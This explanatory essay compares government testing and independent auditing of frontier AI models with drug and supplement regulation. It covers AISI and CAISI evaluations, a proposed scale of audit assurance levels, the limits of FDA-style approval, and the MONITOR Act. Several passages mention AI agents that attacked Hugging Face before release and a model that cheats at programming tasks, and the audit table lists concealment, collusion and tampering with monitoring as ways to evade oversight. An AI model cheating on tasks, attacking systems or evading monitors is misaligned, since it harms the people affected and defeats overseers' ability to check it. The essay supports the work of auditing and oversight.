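Government bodies in the United States and the UK test AI models but cannot stop their release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. The UK's AISI tests for many of the same risks, and also tests whether models can act autonomously and whether their safeguards work.

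The government institutes that test AI models don't endorse them. When Britain set up its institute in 2023, the government said it was not a regulator and its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe. NIST's reports routinely include a notice that naming a commercial product does not imply a recommendation. An FDA approval letter, by contrast, approves a particular product for a particular use.

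A reassuring government result may also soon go out of date. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text it processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at 100 million. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes performance with that setup and budget and should not be presented as a ceiling on the model's ability. The claim "AISI found that our model could not complete the attack" might therefore no longer be true if the model had a larger budget.

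The public sometimes learns of the results only through the developer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said it had worked with both governments' institutes and had given outside assessors early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It said it reported their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant." A developer that chooses which findings to include can make mixed results look better than they are, though AISI also publishes some of its own work, including the unflattering study of GPT-6 Astra.

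"Tested by the UK government" would be accurate on a launch page for Astra, but misleading if the page said nothing more about the testing, because many readers would assume that the model had passed.

### Levels of assurance

Buyers could more easily compare such statements if assessors used common terms for how thorough their assessments were. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The level describes how much confidence an audit justifies in its findings, so a high-level audit could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

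| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of the model from outside, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, safety documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
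| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

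At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered, so they can notice if a company has published only its favorable results. An AAL-2 auditor with Quincy's full data would have seen that Prevagen failed to beat the placebo overall. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies.

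The paper estimates, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Even $1 million is a tiny share of revenue for any developer large enough to need a published safety framework in California, so cost is a weak objection for the companies that matter most, though a small developer could struggle to pay. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit from demand for audits. The paper does propose checks on auditors, such as a body to audit them and disclosure of their financial ties.

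Transluce's pilot is closest to AAL-1 in length, though it includes some of the internal documents expected at AAL-2. METR's work at Anthropic has more features of AAL-2. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and a shared scale would help people there tell a three-week review from a six-month one.

Supplement makers already pay outside organizations to check their products. The US Pharmacopeia (USP), a nonprofit that sets standards for medicines, and NSF, a testing organization, let companies put a seal on products that pass. To earn the USP seal, a product must contain the listed ingredients in the stated amounts, must not contain harmful levels of specified contaminants, and must dissolve properly in the body. USP also checks the factory. These checks don't test whether a supplement works, so a seal on a bottle of melatonin is not evidence that melatonin helps people sleep.

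An AAL-2 auditor who confirms that a developer ran its tests as described is doing something similar. Those tests may still predict the model's behavior poorly. Auditors who choose their own tests and attack the safeguards themselves go further than a seal does, because they examine what the product does as well as how the company made it. But a seal can stay accurate for longer than an audit, because a vitamin factory can make the same tablet for years. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system, and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

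### Approval before release

Drug approval goes further than any of these arrangements because the FDA can keep a drug off the market. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and grants or refuses a license partly on the results. They give several reasons to doubt that this would suit frontier AI.

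To approve a product, a regulator has to know what it is. A drug is defined as a molecule at a dose for a condition, but an AI developer can change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards every week, and a customer can train the model further. Requiring a new license for every change would make releases impractical, but without any relicensing, the model in use could soon differ from the one approved.

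Experiments are also most useful when people know roughly what harm to look for. Researchers running a drug trial can count heart attacks and compare the number with a control group's. For some AI risks, nobody can confidently list the possible harms, let alone assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell add that the risks may spread from one system or user to others, whereas a drug mostly harms the person who takes it. They also say that responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that build on the model and its users.

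They leave open the possibility that approval could work, but think governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their testing methods. That order seems right, although waiting for mature methods is risky if the models improve faster than the tests.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, drew a more encouraging lesson in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), emphasizing that the FDA's control over market entry makes companies produce information that would not otherwise exist. A drug company can't sell a new drug without approval, so it pays for the trial. Once a product is on sale, the agency has much less leverage, as the history of supplements confirms. AI Now also pointed out that the FDA evaluates whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe. An AI regulator that looked only at catastrophic risk would not check developers'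 claims about benefits.

The FDA gained its powers over new drugs in stages. A poisonous liquid medicine killed about a hundred Americans in 1937, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress required proof of effectiveness only in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. An AI approval agency might likewise begin with a narrow question and a fairly crude standard.

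Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create the closest American equivalent by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of early December 2026, it was still a proposal.

The hardest objection is that the regulator would have to decide using imperfect tests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are too dangerous to release, and the regulator's tests catch 70% of those and wrongly fail 5% of the others.

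| | Approved | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Too dangerous to release | 6 | 14 |
| Acceptable | 931 | 49 |

Approval would cut the share of dangerous models on the market from 2% to about 0.6%. But nearly four in five of the blocked models would be acceptable, and their developers could fairly complain. Whether approval is worthwhile depends on how much harm the dangerous models could do. The 49 needless delays would be justified if a dangerous model could help kill thousands of people, but not if it would only sometimes cheat at programming tasks. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain, which is part of the objection.

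A license could also protect large companies from small rivals that can't afford the process, and foreign developers may not apply for one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said that the V4 model it released in April 2026 was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If people can download a foreign model of similar ability, a long American review delays access to that ability only briefly. This is a good argument for making reviews fast and limiting them to the most capable models, but a weaker one for having no reviews, since people understand the dangers of the newest models least.

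Approval at release would also come too late for harm that begins inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without having been released. An approval law would have to cover internal use as well, or leave that to embedded assessors.

### Why the upper tier matters

In supplement law, a company that pays for drug trials gets to make claims its competitors can't. It may print "treats insomnia," while the seller of an unapproved herb may only print something like "supports restful sleep." The disclaimer marks this difference, and the FDA enforces it, though imperfectly.

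An AI developer that submits to a deep audit doesn't gain the right to make claims that less thoroughly tested rivals can't. It may say that outsiders examined its model for six months, but a rival that hired a friendly consultant for a week can also advertise its model as "independently tested." A fixed disclaimer would not help readers tell the two apart.

An upper tier would be useful only if companies could reach it. The therapy chatbot Woebot never obtained approval. Developers now replace their models within months, so an agency that took two years to decide would mostly approve products nobody used any more. Every current model would sit in the lower tier with the same notice.

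A supplement maker can avoid FDA drug review by making a weaker claim, but under a law like the MONITOR Act, a frontier developer would need permission to release an advanced model whatever it said about it. That permission might not cover the developer's claims, however. When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the label, including what the company may say the drug does. If an AI regulator decided only that a model was safe enough to release, the developer could still call it "best aligned" on the launch page without anyone in government having looked at the evidence.
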